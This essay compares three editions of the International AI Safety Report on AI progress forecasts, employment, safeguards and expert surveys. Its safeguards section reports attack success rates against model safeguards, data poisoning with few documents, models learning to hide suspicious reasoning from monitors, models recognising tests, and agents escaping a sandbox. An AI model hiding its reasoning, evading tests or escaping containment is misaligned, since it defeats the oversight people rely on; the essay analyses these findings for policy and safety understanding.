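The reports are more precise about the inputs to AI development than about the capabilities that result. The 2024 and 2025 editions estimate that the computing power used to train the largest models grows about fourfold a year, and the 2026 edition estimates about fivefold. Across the three editions, the estimated yearly gain in how efficiently developers use that power went from 1.5–3 times to about 3 times, then to 2–6 times. The key information in the 2026 chapter gives 125-fold growth in training compute by 2030, but the main text gives roughly 3,000-fold. At fivefold growth a year, the first figure corresponds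 to three years (5³ = 125) and the second to five (5⁵ = 3,125). The reports contain no reliable way to predict from either figure what AI will be able to do.

### The Chair's note on o3

OpenAI announced its o3 results after the writers of the 2025 Report had finished, so the Report's account of progress was already out of date when it was published. In his Chair's note, Bengio compared o3 with earlier models on four hard tests of mathematics, abstract reasoning and programming. One was FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems that mathematicians wrote to be difficult for AI. o3 raised the best score on it from 2% to 24%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

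OpenAI's o3 made the breakthrough that Bengio and many other experts had thought out of reach on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning. In the dispute over scaling, sceptics had counted weak abstraction among the failings that more training would not fix. But o3 had also benefited from a different kind of scaling, in which developers let a finished model use more computing power on each problem. Both sides could therefore find some support in the result, since o3 had passed a supposed limit without being a wholly new kind of AI, but bigger training runs alone had not made this possible.

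Using more computing power makes each answer more expensive. Bengio pointed to the R1 model, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, as a sign that researchers were bringing the cost down. He wrote that the pace of progress "may remain high or even accelerate", and that researchers needed to understand how much AI was speeding up its own development.

The team added footnotes referring readers to the note in several key findings and in the section on future capabilities, but did not rewrite the chapters. It also left the sentence about the three speeds unchanged. That sentence did not strictly need correcting, because its range already extended to "extremely rapid" and so covered even a surprise this large.

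The note is also unusual in the series because a named expert records what he used to believe and says that he changed his mind. That is more useful for tracing how opinion changed than another sentence about "some experts".

### Four scenarios for 2030

The 2026 Report replaces the three speeds with four scenarios from the OECD, set out in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026). Bengio and colleagues treat all four as plausible.

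| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | How it could happen | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Do tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of human help | Current methods hit fundamental limits, or investment falls | Speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Work as useful assistants that can use a computer, but are poor at learning new skills | Scaling continues with lower returns | Discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
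| Progress continues | Complete many professional digital tasks that take people a month | Computing power keeps growing and developers overcome current limits | Moore's law, the doubling of computing power on chips about every two years |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive tasks and learn as they work | Major breakthroughs, with AI helping to develop AI | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

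The chapter also extends the trend in the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete, this time at a success rate of 80% instead of half. In 2025 that length was about half an hour of a person's work, and it had been doubling roughly every seven months. If it continued to do so, the length would be:

30 minutes × 2^(months ÷ 7)

Counting from the end of 2025, this gives about 58 hours (roughly seven working days) at the start of 2030 and about 190 hours (more than a working month) at the end. Bengio and colleagues expect tasks of several days "by 2030" if the trend holds, while in the OECD's "Progress continues" scenario AI does month-long tasks. The two are consistent only because the projected task length more than triples during 2030, so that several days fits the start of the year and a month fits the end.

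### Forecasts with numbers

The Forecasting Research Institute provided figures to go with the scenarios. Its *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* describes the institute's panel of more than 330 experts and 60 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate geopolitical predictions. In the forecasts that Bengio and colleagues cite, experts saw a 50% chance that AI would score 55% on undergraduate-level FrontierMath problems by 2027, and 75% by 2030. The median forecast was that AI would use 7.4% of US electricity by the end of 2030.

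The chapter cites a separate pilot study of whether AI research might suddenly speed up. Forecasters estimated the chance that the next few years would include a two-year period with as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters.

This last result is the best record of disagreement in the editions' treatment of pace. It gives the median answers of two identified groups about the same event, so another team could ask the same groups the same question a year later. But the medians hide any split within each group. A median of 20% could mean that nearly everyone said 20%, or that one camp said 2%, another said 60%, and a few people fell in between.

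The OECD scenarios also improve on "some experts" by defining the possibilities clearly. "Progress stalls" requires the gains to stop after 2025, so later events can count against it, whereas "slowly" was too vague to refute. But the scenarios don't show how many experts expect each one, and they aren't meant to. The UK government's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, a separate exercise with five scenarios, explains that such scenarios help policymakers find plans that would work in a range of futures and "are not predictions". A good set for that purpose might include a future that hardly any expert considers likely.

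The obvious remedy is to ask experts how probable each scenario is, but this is easy to get wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of an expert panel what share of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of the progress that had occurred. It then published the result as if it were the probability that experts gave to rapid progress, an error the blogger titotal described in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. Someone who thinks rapid progress only slightly more likely than not might answer 90%, because by 2030 the outcome should be plain to nearly everyone. The institute has since corrected its report and the post that announced the panel, *Introducing LEAP*.

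### How quickly the 2026 findings aged

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reported that the length of task AI could complete at the same 80% success rate had risen from half an hour to three hours in April, two months after the 2026 Report came out. This sixfold increase, about 2.6 doublings, would have taken 18 months at the old pace but took well under a year. Todd, a writer who is also on the institute's forecasting panel, had predicted six hours by the end of 2026 and in October thought this was on track.

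Bengio and colleagues had expected AI to handle tasks of several hours by 2027, so their extrapolation was too slow. They also wrote that reliable automation of long or complex tasks "remains infeasible", adding "for now", but three hours of programming is a long task by 2025 standards. Their cautions about the measure still apply. Many professions would not accept a tool that fails one time in five, and the test tasks leave out many of the complications of real work, such as incomplete information and coordination with others.

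The FrontierMath figures went out of date even faster. The chapter gives GPT-5's score as about 25%, but the best score had already reached 40.7% by the end of 2025, before the chapter was published, according to Epoch AI. By September 2026, the best score was 94%, according to Todd.

That appears to beat the experts' forecast for 2030 by more than three years. The comparison is inexact because Bengio and colleagues describe the forecast as covering only undergraduate-level problems. But about a quarter of FrontierMath is at its easiest level, and even if all the problems AI failed to solve were in that quarter, it would have solved 76% of the problems there.

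Nothing in the three editions suggests that AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics as early as 2026. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would not solve an open problem of the stature of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published its AI's solution to one of the Prize problems, on the equations of fluid flow.

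### Too low, or too wide to be wrong

Todd compared forecasts from several groups with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most. Experts had also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters underestimated revenue as well as test scores. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies had passed that by July.

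Todd scored his own predictions along with everyone else's and found that two of his five formal forecasts were much too low. He thinks this was partly because progress had sped up in 2024 and he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. The 2025 Report may have taken many of its wide-ranging positions for the same reason, since it was finished just as the faster trend was becoming visible.

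His account needs some qualification. Test scores and revenue are easy to count, and AI may have advanced less in skills that are harder to measure. Some forecasters were also accurate. Epoch AI checked a survey of predictions for 2025 and found the median almost exactly right on FrontierMath (40%, against an actual 40.7%) and about right on a test of AI research engineering. The clearest miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the median was 20 percentage points too low. People who followed AI closely could evidently forecast some results a year ahead, though the larger errors were still underestimates, as Todd describes.

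Progress has also been slower than the boldest forecasts. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved 70 to 90% as quickly as in *AI 2027*, a scenario of especially fast progress. But *AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would have annual revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion.

The range in the first two editions, from "slowly" to "extremely rapidly", was too wide to be wrong because it excluded little except a complete halt. The 2026 range includes even a halt. The 2026 Report also gives numbers that could be wrong, and most of those that can already be checked were too low.

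Bengio and colleagues looked back at the earlier range and judged that developments since January 2025 had "largely remained consistent" with the rapid trajectories in the previous edition. Looking back like this is useful in a series, but because nobody had defined "rapid", a reader can't check the verdict or tell how close events came to "extremely rapid".

A wide range of forecasts was defensible in May 2024, when researchers had no agreed method of forecasting progress. But policymakers could not tell from it how likely each pace was. A minister who read the 2025 Report would have learned that both slow and extremely rapid progress had expert support, and could reasonably have planned for whichever was more convenient.

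### How economists divide over jobs

| | What economists expect | Evidence on employment |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Report | "Many" expect new jobs and demand elsewhere to offset losses, "possibly completely" | Less work and lower earnings for freelance writers and editors |
| 2025 Report | "Many" expect an offset, "partly or potentially even completely" | A 2% fall in writing jobs on one online platform |
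| 2026 Report | "Some" expect an offset, "others" argue that employment and wages could fall significantly | No effect on overall employment, some signs of falling demand for early-career workers |

All three editions report disagreement, but the 2026 edition seems to give pessimists more weight. The first two summaries say that "many economists" expect new jobs to make up for lost ones, and they don't mention anyone who disagrees. The Interim Report's chapter calls the prediction of a dramatic fall in the demand for labour "relatively fringe" among economists, and the 2025 chapter calls such claims "controversial". The 2026 summary gives the pessimists' view in half of a sentence and doesn't describe them as a minority.

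This comparison is fairer than most in the series, since all three statements describe what economists expect about nearly the same outcome. It suggests that the pessimistic view became more respectable, but the writers cite no survey of economists to support the change and may have only wanted a more balanced sentence.

Optimists argue largely from history. Automation has destroyed particular jobs for two centuries, but it has also made goods cheaper, raised demand and created new kinds of work. More than 60% of Americans employed in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. Even if the optimists are right, the transition can hurt workers who lose their jobs. The 2025 chapter cites estimates that those who find new ones earn 5 to 30% less for as long as 20 years.

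Pessimists argue that AI could break this pattern. Earlier machines took over only some tasks, but AI that did nearly everything more cheaply than people would also take over the new tasks. Wages could then collapse in many sectors. Some demand for human work might survive because customers prefer a person or society wants one in charge.

Optimists and pessimists about jobs could accept each other's reasoning and still disagree, because the pessimistic conclusion depends on AI reaching a level of capability that many optimists do not expect. Bengio and colleagues identify this difference in expectations as one of the main sources of the dispute, along with disagreement over whether new kinds of work will appear. Experts are unlikely to agree on jobs until they agree more closely on the pace and limits of AI progress.

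### What the employment data can show

Between 2024 and 2026, the evidence on jobs changed more than the experts' opinions did. In 2024 and 2025, most of the evidence concerned productivity or freelancers on online platforms. The 2026 edition cites two national studies, from Denmark and the United States, that found no discernible link between AI and overall employment. Other American studies found that employment had fallen since late 2022 among younger workers in the jobs most exposed to AI, while it held steady or rose among older workers in the same jobs. In Britain, firms with high exposure to AI had slowed hiring, particularly of junior staff.

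These findings are consistent with each other. Suppose young workers in exposed jobs make up 2% of a country's workforce and their employment falls by 10%. Total employment would fall by only 0.2%, which could easily be lost in normal fluctuations or offset by other hiring. Demand can also shift between occupations. On one online market, requests for writing and translation fell sharply after ChatGPT appeared, but requests for machine learning programming rose by 24%.

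The summary slightly overstates the research. According to the summary, early evidence "shows no effect on overall employment", but the studies found no discernible relationship, and a small effect could have gone undetected. Many studies also measure "exposure", meaning how much of a job AI could in principle do or assist with, because data on who uses AI at work are scarce. The best-known exposure figures, 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones, appear in all three editions, but they come from the same estimate each time, so the repetition adds no evidence.

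The pattern among young workers may have arisen because AI has so far taken over mostly beginners' work, so employers need fewer beginners. Research that Bengio and colleagues cite found that when a technology automates the easier tasks in a job, the job demands more skill and pays better but employs fewer people, while automating the expert tasks opens the job to more people at lower pay. However, firms often cut junior hiring first when business is weak, so the studies of young workers do not establish that AI caused the pattern.

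By October 2026, AI had still not had a large effect on total employment or economic output, according to Todd. Most forecasters had predicted this correctly, though they had underestimated what AI would be able to do. Slow adoption probably explains part of the gap between AI's abilities and its economic effect. The share of American workers using general-purpose AI rose from 30% to 46% between December 2024 and mid-2025, but using a chatbot is a much smaller change than reorganising a firm around it. Hospitals, for example, often need three to five more years to adopt a diagnostic system that already matches doctors in research settings.

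Total employment has been stable, which gives the optimists some support. But this is weak evidence against the pessimists, because their argument is about AI that can do nearly all work more cheaply than people.

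## Whether safeguards can give assurance

How much the pace of AI progress matters depends partly on whether developers can keep their systems from causing harm, and on whether anyone can show that they have. The 2024 Report identified no method that could give such assurance. The 2025 and 2026 Reports do not overturn that judgement, although they sound more hopeful about the safeguards.

### From "no guarantees" to "improving"

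The Interim Report states, in a heading of its summary, that no known method provides "strong assurances or guarantees" against harm from general-purpose AI. The 2025 Report says that risk management techniques are "nascent, but progress is possible". The 2026 Report says in its summary that technical safeguards are "improving but still show significant limitations", and the summary does not use the words "guarantee" or "assurance".

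The first statement is about whether any method can give assurance, the second is about how mature a field is, and the third is about how well safeguards work. The steady progress they suggest when read in order may therefore reflect the change of subject. The chapters allow a fairer comparison.

| | Can anyone guarantee safety? | Can developers prevent openly harmful behaviour? | How hard is it to get round safeguards? |
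|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Report | No single method gives "full or partial guarantees" | Not reliably | "Low to moderate effort" |
| 2025 Report | Not even approximately | Not reliably | "Low to moderate effort" |
| Second Key Update | Overall effectiveness "remains uncertain" | Only some of it | Skilled attackers succeed about half the time within 10 attempts |
| 2026 Report | Mathematical proofs do not yet work for large models | They "cannot fully prevent" it | Harder than before, but success rates are "relatively high" |

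Only the findings on attacks clearly changed; the conclusion about guarantees did not. The 2026 wording, "cannot fully prevent", is slightly milder than the earlier "cannot reliably prevent", since a safeguard that worked 999 times in 1,000 might count as reliable even though it sometimes failed. But the same 2026 chapter also states that safeguards "do not reliably prevent harmful behaviour in all contexts", so the milder phrase is weak evidence of a new judgement.

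The emphasis changed more. Because no single method could guarantee safety, the Interim Report's chapter already recommended defence in depth, which means using several safeguards so that one can stop what another misses. The idea gets one sentence in the 2025 summary. In the 2026 summary, the heading on safeguards, which had described the problem in 2024, describes this partial remedy: "Layering multiple approaches offers more robust risk management".

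### What a guarantee would require

Some other industries can estimate risk numerically. The Interim Report gives the example of nuclear regulators, who require operators to keep the estimated chance of a radioactive release beyond the plant below one in a million. Engineers can make such estimates because they know what each part of a reactor does and how it can fail. AI developers train their models instead of designing them part by part, and understand little of how they work inside. Bengio et al. wrote in 2025 that computer scientists cannot promise that "System X will not do Y".

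Testing alone is a poor substitute. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a million uses, a developer would need about three million tests without a failure:

0.999999^3,000,000 ≈ 0.05

The tests would also have to resemble real use, including use by people who are trying to make the system fail.

Some researchers hope to build AI that is safe by design. The 2025 chapter describes a common version with three parts: a specification of unacceptable outcomes, a model of the world that predicts each action's outcome, and a verifier that blocks any action predicted to have an unacceptable one. A proof of safety based on these parts could cover situations that nobody had tested. But it would be only as good as the specification and the model of the world, and nobody had demonstrated a practical version for general-purpose AI. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported "significant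 debate among experts" over how promising such proofs are, and over attempts to read a model's internal workings.

In a safety case, the developer must present a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. This is a lower standard than proof. Aviation and medical device companies already make safety cases. According to the Second Key Update, several leading AI developers now refer to them in their policies, but experts dispute whether the method suits general-purpose AI. The update also cites an OECD analysis of 20 organisations, few of which systematically checked whether their documented controls worked in practice.

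### Resistance to attack

The best numbers on safeguards come from attempts to bypass them. The 2025 Report gives no overall success rate for these attempts, but it mentions that users bypassed the safeguards of OpenAI's o1 within days of its release.

The Second Key Update covers prompt injection, in which an attacker gives a model inputs written to defeat its safeguards. One study collected more than 60,000 successful attacks from volunteers. Developers' own figures for major models released between spring 2024 and summer 2025 showed success rates "falling slightly", but attackers with 10 attempts still succeeded about half the time. The 2026 chapter, published two months later, charts essentially the same data but describes it in slightly more encouraging terms. It reports that the rate "has been falling", without "slightly", and in its summary Bengio and colleagues write that attacks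 "have become more difficult".

The number of attempts matters a great deal. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, a 50% success rate within 10 attempts would mean about 7% for each one:

1 − (1 − 0.067)^10 ≈ 0.50

A company could accurately claim that such a safeguard stops 93% of attempts, even though an attacker who tried 50 times would have a 97% chance of getting through at least once if the attempts were independent. They are not independent in practice, because real attackers learn from their failures.

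Other findings in the update are less encouraging. Some evidence suggests that breaking safeguards is becoming cheaper relative to building and maintaining them. As few as 250 malicious documents in a model's training data can plant unwanted behaviour, whatever the model's size. Developers of open-weight models have tried to remove dangerous knowledge after training, but others can restore it by retraining the model on fewer than 100 examples. Leaving harmful material out of the training data seems to work better.

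### Twelve companies with safety frameworks

Companies have also written down what they will do as their models become more dangerous. These Frontier AI Safety Frameworks rely mostly on if-then commitments, under which the company will apply certain protections if a model reaches a certain level of dangerous capability. Sixteen developers each promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to publish such a framework.

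The Second Key Update counts at least 12 companies with a framework, more than double the number at the start of 2025. The 2026 summary says that 12 companies "published or updated" one in 2025. Both list the same 12, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Amazon and xAI. Only the Key Update's wording shows growth, because the summary's wording also covers companies that revised an existing framework.

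Some frameworks commit a company to more than others. When Bengio and colleagues compared them, Meta had committed to not releasing a model at the "high" risk level and to stopping development at the "critical" level. Nvidia required a detailed risk assessment and approval from an independent committee at its highest level. Anthropic had not yet defined the levels above its third. The frameworks typically set no numerical limit on risk, unlike rules in aviation or nuclear power. Outsiders also have no established way to check, before a release, a company's decision that a risk is acceptable.

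A framework is therefore evidence of what a company intends, and companies do not always follow through. One study that both editions cite found that developers had kept earlier voluntary promises unevenly, doing best on marking AI-generated content and worst on protecting model weights from theft. A few governments, including the EU and California, have begun to turn parts of the frameworks into law, but in early 2026 it was too soon to judge the effect.

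The 2024 Interim Report said more work was needed to find out whether such thresholds keep risk at an acceptable level. The 2026 chapter still calls the frameworks' effectiveness uncertain.

### The case for layers

People who think layered safeguards can be enough point out that society rarely demands guarantees. Vaccines, masks and hand-washing all fail sometimes, but together they greatly reduce infection. An AI developer can likewise train a model to refuse dangerous requests, filter what goes in and comes out, and watch for suspicious users. Suppose three such layers each miss 10% of attacks, and their failures are unrelated. The share that gets through all three is:

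0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or one in 1,000

This is a good argument for using layers, but the result depends on the failures being unrelated. If an attack that beats the first layer has an even chance of beating each of the others, the share rises to:

0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025, or one in 40

The Second Key Update cites research in which attackers broke through several layers of safeguards by designing an attack for each one. One safeguard can also weaken another. Developers can monitor the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but if they also use that reasoning to correct the model in training, the model may learn to hide suspicious steps while still behaving badly.

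To know whether layers of safeguards are enough, a developer has to know how often they fail together, and most of that knowledge comes from tests. In the 2026 summary, Bengio and colleagues warn that pre-release test results do not reliably predict "real-world utility or risk". The Interim Report had already cautioned that tests often miss hazards, but the problem has grown, partly because models now often recognise when they are being tested.

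Both sides can cite the July 2026 incidents. OpenAI's agents escaped from a sandbox, and the 2026 chapter describes sandboxing as an effective way to limit the harm an agent can do. Supporters of layered safeguards can reply that OpenAI had removed the guardrails for the test, so it was relying on fewer layers than usual.

Layered safeguards give the most assurance where failures are common enough to count and mild enough to recover from. A company can measure how often its chatbot produces insults and add filters until the rate is tolerable. This method doesn't work for safeguards against a biological attack, because a single failure could be catastrophic and a few years without an attack would prove little. For such risks, the most dependable layers may be outside the AI system, such as controls on the materials needed to make a weapon, because their strength does not depend on predicting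 what a model will do.

Bengio and colleagues write that layering safeguards "can offer much stronger protection", but they do not claim that it is enough. They list a weakness for each of the 17 kinds of safeguard in their table and recommend none over the others.

### Agreeing on danger and agreeing on safety

Experts can agree that nobody can show an AI system is safe without agreeing that it is dangerous, because it may be safe even if no one can demonstrate it. Their agreement also gives them no more reason to call the system safe.

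Suppose 70% of experts believe this year that no method can give assurance, and 99% believe it in five years. The consensus would be much firmer, but if the 99% are right, nobody would have a sound basis for declaring any advanced system safe. For experts to agree with good reason that a particular system is safe, researchers would first have to find a method that gives assurance, which would make the current consensus false. The system would then have to pass.

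One well-documented failure can convince experts that a system is dangerous, but to agree that it is safe, they have to be confident about all the ways people might use or attack it. A new model can also reopen the question. Over a series of reports, experts could therefore become steadily firmer about danger, as the IPCC did about human influence on the climate, without ever coming close to agreeing that AI is safe. This matters for proposals to require scientific consensus on safety before anyone builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

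The latest wording suggests firmer agreement that safeguards fall short. In November 2025 the Second Key Update reported "significant disagreement" about whether current approaches were appropriate or sufficient. Less than three months later, the conclusion of the 2026 report stated that contributors largely agreed that current risk management is insufficient. The update does not specify who disagreed, so the two statements may describe different groups, and opinion may not have shifted.

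The series has recorded one consensus that resembles agreement on safety, which is that the AI of 2024 could not cause a loss of control. That consensus was based on the limits of what AI could do, not on safeguards. Bengio and others noted in 2024 that a safety case is easier to make for a less capable system. This kind of reassurance no longer holds once AI becomes capable enough, as has already happened with biological weapons, so a later consensus on safety would have to be based on safeguards.

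## What the changes in wording have in common

Between 2024 and 2026, the reports' wording mostly grew firmer about what AI systems can do and what people have done with them. The 2026 edition records about as much disagreement among experts over what to expect as the 2024 edition did.

New evidence may explain this pattern, but the reports' scope, lead writers and length also changed, as did the AI systems under discussion. Surveys of AI researchers and forecasters provide a separate check, although few repeat a question with the same people.

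### The claims side by side

| Claim | Interim Report | 2025 Report | 2026 Report | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake content harms people | "Relatively well-documented" | Common, but no reliable statistics | "Well-documented", little systematic data | Evidence: hardly changed |
| AI helps people obtain biological weapons | "No strong evidence" | A model "sometimes" planned better than experts | Developers "could not exclude" it | Evidence: stronger on AI's knowledge, still mixed on real-world help |
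| AI can carry out cyberattacks | No "substantial evidence" for sophisticated tasks | Low- and medium-complexity tasks | More parts of an attack automated | Evidence: stronger |
| Models recognise tests | Not in the summary | Possible in principle | "Regularly" happens | Evidence: stronger |
| Safeguards resist attack | Broken with "low to moderate effort" | Same | Attacks "more difficult" | Evidence: stronger |
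| AI has already affected jobs | Losses among some freelancers | Losses on one online platform | No overall effect, some signs among young workers | Evidence: broader |
| A method can guarantee safety | None can | None can | Proofs do not yet work for large models | No clear change |
| Present systems could cause loss of control | "Broad consensus" that they could not | Same | They "lack the capabilities" | Agreement: no longer mentioned |
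| Future systems could cause loss of control | Three positions, one "low-likelihood" | Three positions, one "modest-likelihood" | Two positions | Agreement: still split. Likelihood: undefined words |
| AI will progress at a certain pace | Slow to extremely rapid | Same | Plateau to dramatic acceleration | Agreement: still split |
| New jobs will make up for lost ones | "Many" economists expect it | Same | "Some" do, "others" do not | Agreement: perhaps weaker |
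| AI favours attackers over defenders | No substantial evidence of a shift | "Unclear" | "Uncertain" | Still open |

The evidence grew clearly on cyberattacks, jobs, attacks on safeguards and models' ability to recognize when they are being tested, and partly on biological weapons. Some of the new findings were reassuring, such as that safeguards had become harder to break and that total employment had held steady.

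None of the rows shows experts moving closer together about the future, and on jobs they may have moved apart. The 2026 introduction may be an exception. In it, Bengio and colleagues write that "most experts expect that AI will continue to improve", while the earlier introductions and summaries contain no such claim about most experts. But this is a modest point of agreement, since it doesn't specify how fast AI will improve, and Bengio and colleagues treat a plateau as plausible in the same edition.

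Nearly all the evidence statements are about the present, while nearly all the agreement statements are about the future, so the table can't show that evidence in general builds up more easily than agreement. The pattern may only reflect that people can test models that have been released but not models that don't exist yet.

There is also reason to expect disagreement to outlast better evidence about AI. The Interim Report's summary attributes differing views on the gravest risks partly to different expectations about what society will do to limit them and how well that will work, and laboratory studies of AI models can't settle how governments will behave.

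### Other explanations for the changes

The Interim Report and the 2025 Report have sections on the same 13 risks. The 2026 Report has eight such sections, seven of which continue earlier ones. It dropped the sections on bias, privacy, copyright, the environment, market concentration, and the gap between the few countries that lead AI research and the rest.

The new section is about human autonomy, people's ability to make informed choices and act on them. It covers early evidence that relying on AI can weaken critical thinking, and the tens of millions of people who use AI companion apps. The earlier editions have no such section to compare it with.

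The narrower scope barely affects the comparisons in the table, since nearly all the rows cover subjects that stayed in the series. But it weakens comparisons of statements about AI risk as a whole, such as the 2026 finding that the evidence for several risks has grown. The January 2025 Report included biased outputs and privacy violations among the harms that were already well established. Dropping well-established harms and keeping uncertain ones should make a report's evidence look weaker and its disagreements more prominent. The general passages of the 2026 Report changed in the opposite direction, so the new scope does not explain those changes.

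Changes in authorship mainly weaken comparisons between 2025 and 2026. Clare and Prunkl took over as lead writers between those editions, and only four people besides Bengio wrote for all three (Rishi Bommasani, Stephen Casper, Vasilios Mavroudis and Kwan Yee Ng). Comparisons between May 2024 and January 2025 are safer because the lead writers were the same. They kept a sentence about loss of control almost intact but replaced "low-likelihood" with "modest-likelihood", probably deliberately, though they did not explain the change. The change from "many" economists to "some" came with a new team and may be only a matter of style. Any comparison that depends on one such word has this weakness, but findings that include a number are less affected.

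The main text more than doubled in length and then lost about a third, with the conclusion starting on page 83 of the Interim Report, page 214 of the 2025 Report and page 146 of the 2026 Report. The 2026 Report is the first to thank a copyeditor, and its prose is plainer. Cutting weakens comparisons that depend on something missing from the later text, such as the consensus about present systems, the third position on loss of control, or the summary's statement about guarantees. An editor who has to reduce a summary from ten pages to three may well keep a finding but delete the words about who agrees with it.

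A shorter text has less room for opposing views, so the cuts would tend to make experts look more united than they are. The 2026 summary still includes the split among economists and the open question about attackers and defenders. The editing is therefore unlikely to explain the lack of growing agreement.

The most serious problem for the evidence statements is that the AI systems changed between reports. The examples of advanced AI were GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra in May 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro in January 2025, and GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro in 2026. The kinds of system changed too. According to the 2025 summary, most AI agents were not yet reliable enough for widespread use. The 2026 report gave agents such as Claude Code their own row in its table of example systems.

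This affects the comparisons on cyberattacks, biological weapons, test recognition and present loss of control. The Interim Report and the 2026 Report could both be right about automated attacks because AI changed between them, even if no one became more confident. By contrast, the IPCC's attribution statements of 2001 and 2007 both concern the cause of the same warming. By that standard, much of the apparent growth in evidence shows that AI changed, and less of it shows that experts became surer of a fixed claim. The claim about guarantees is less affected, since it concerns methods more than particular systems, and it is also one of the claims that hardly changed.

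### Surveys of AI researchers up to 2023

Other researchers have tried to measure expert opinion, which the editions do not do. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results of three surveys by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. The participants had published at leading AI conferences, and the 2023 survey also included people who had published in a leading journal.

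| | 2016 | 2022 (738 people) | 2023 (2,778 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year with a 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Year with a 50% chance that machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Median probability that such AI turns out extremely badly in the long run, e.g. human extinction | 5% | 5% | 5% |
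| Share who put that probability at 10% or more | not given | 48% | 38% |
| Share who want society to give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

Researchers came to expect powerful AI sooner, but they did not clearly come closer to agreeing with each other. The uncertainty band around the average forecast was narrower in 2023 than in 2022. Grace and colleagues explain that it narrowed because they had surveyed more people and could estimate the average more precisely, not because individual forecasts had converged.

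Agreement grew most clearly on whether safety research deserves more priority. This fits the reports, where several consensus claims are also about what researchers should study.

In 2023, 51% of 661 participants gave at least a 10% chance that people would be unable to control future advanced AI and that this would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. That result is compatible with the three positions in the Interim Report, but it does not show how many people held each one.

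The answers also depended heavily on how the survey worded the question. Participants gave machines an even chance of mastering every task within 17 years when asked for the year by which an event would reach a given probability, but within 34 years when asked for the probability by a given year. That difference is larger than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Participants also expected machines to master every occupation almost 70 years later than every task, although the two milestones are nearly the same.

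A review of such work, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), describes a consistent shift towards earlier dates. The AI Impacts record is less consistent, since the forecast date for automating every occupation was 28 years later in 2022 than in 2016. The review also warns of selection bias and anchoring, in which people stay too close to a figure they have already seen.

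Some of the disagreement may come from what experts have read. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which many AI experts were highly skilled in machine learning but had limited exposure to core AI safety concepts. If that is typical, new test results alone may not bring experts into agreement, because some have not yet considered the arguments the results bear on.

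AI Impacts ran its 2023 survey seven months before the Interim Report, so these figures can't show whether opinion changed between editions. In July 2025, Katja Grace wrote that results from a 2024 survey "should be out soon", in reply to a forum question (AlexChalk, 2025, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*), but they do not seem to have appeared.

### The forecasting panel of 2025 and 2026

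More recent figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which has surveyed the same group of experts regularly since June 2025. The institute recruited 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). It pays them partly according to the accuracy of their forecasts. Selection is still a concern. The industry group, for example, has 57 members from a list of 1,640 candidates. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to match the people they had set out to sample, and the main results did not change.

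In the first three surveys, disagreement between the panel's experts made up 51% of the variation in the forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty made up the other 49%. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar answers on average, so the disagreement was not between professions.

One of the sharpest divisions was over whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%.

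The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) has the best evidence on whether opinions converged. In April and May 2026, the institute repeated a question from the previous summer about how important AI will be to society by 2040. Participants answered on a scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times.

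The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which cut the gap between the two groups by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17. The share of experts who considered level 8 the most likely outcome also rose, from 38% to 53%. One likely reason for the upward shift is that AI kept beating expectations. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which covers a survey from late 2025, reports that AI's test results had already outpaced most participants' short-term forecasts.

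These are limited signs of convergence. 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, but 11% lowered theirs by as much, and the averages do not show whether the spread of forecasts narrowed. The question is also about the size of AI's impact, not whether it is good. Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases and someone who expects it to cause a catastrophe could both answer 9.

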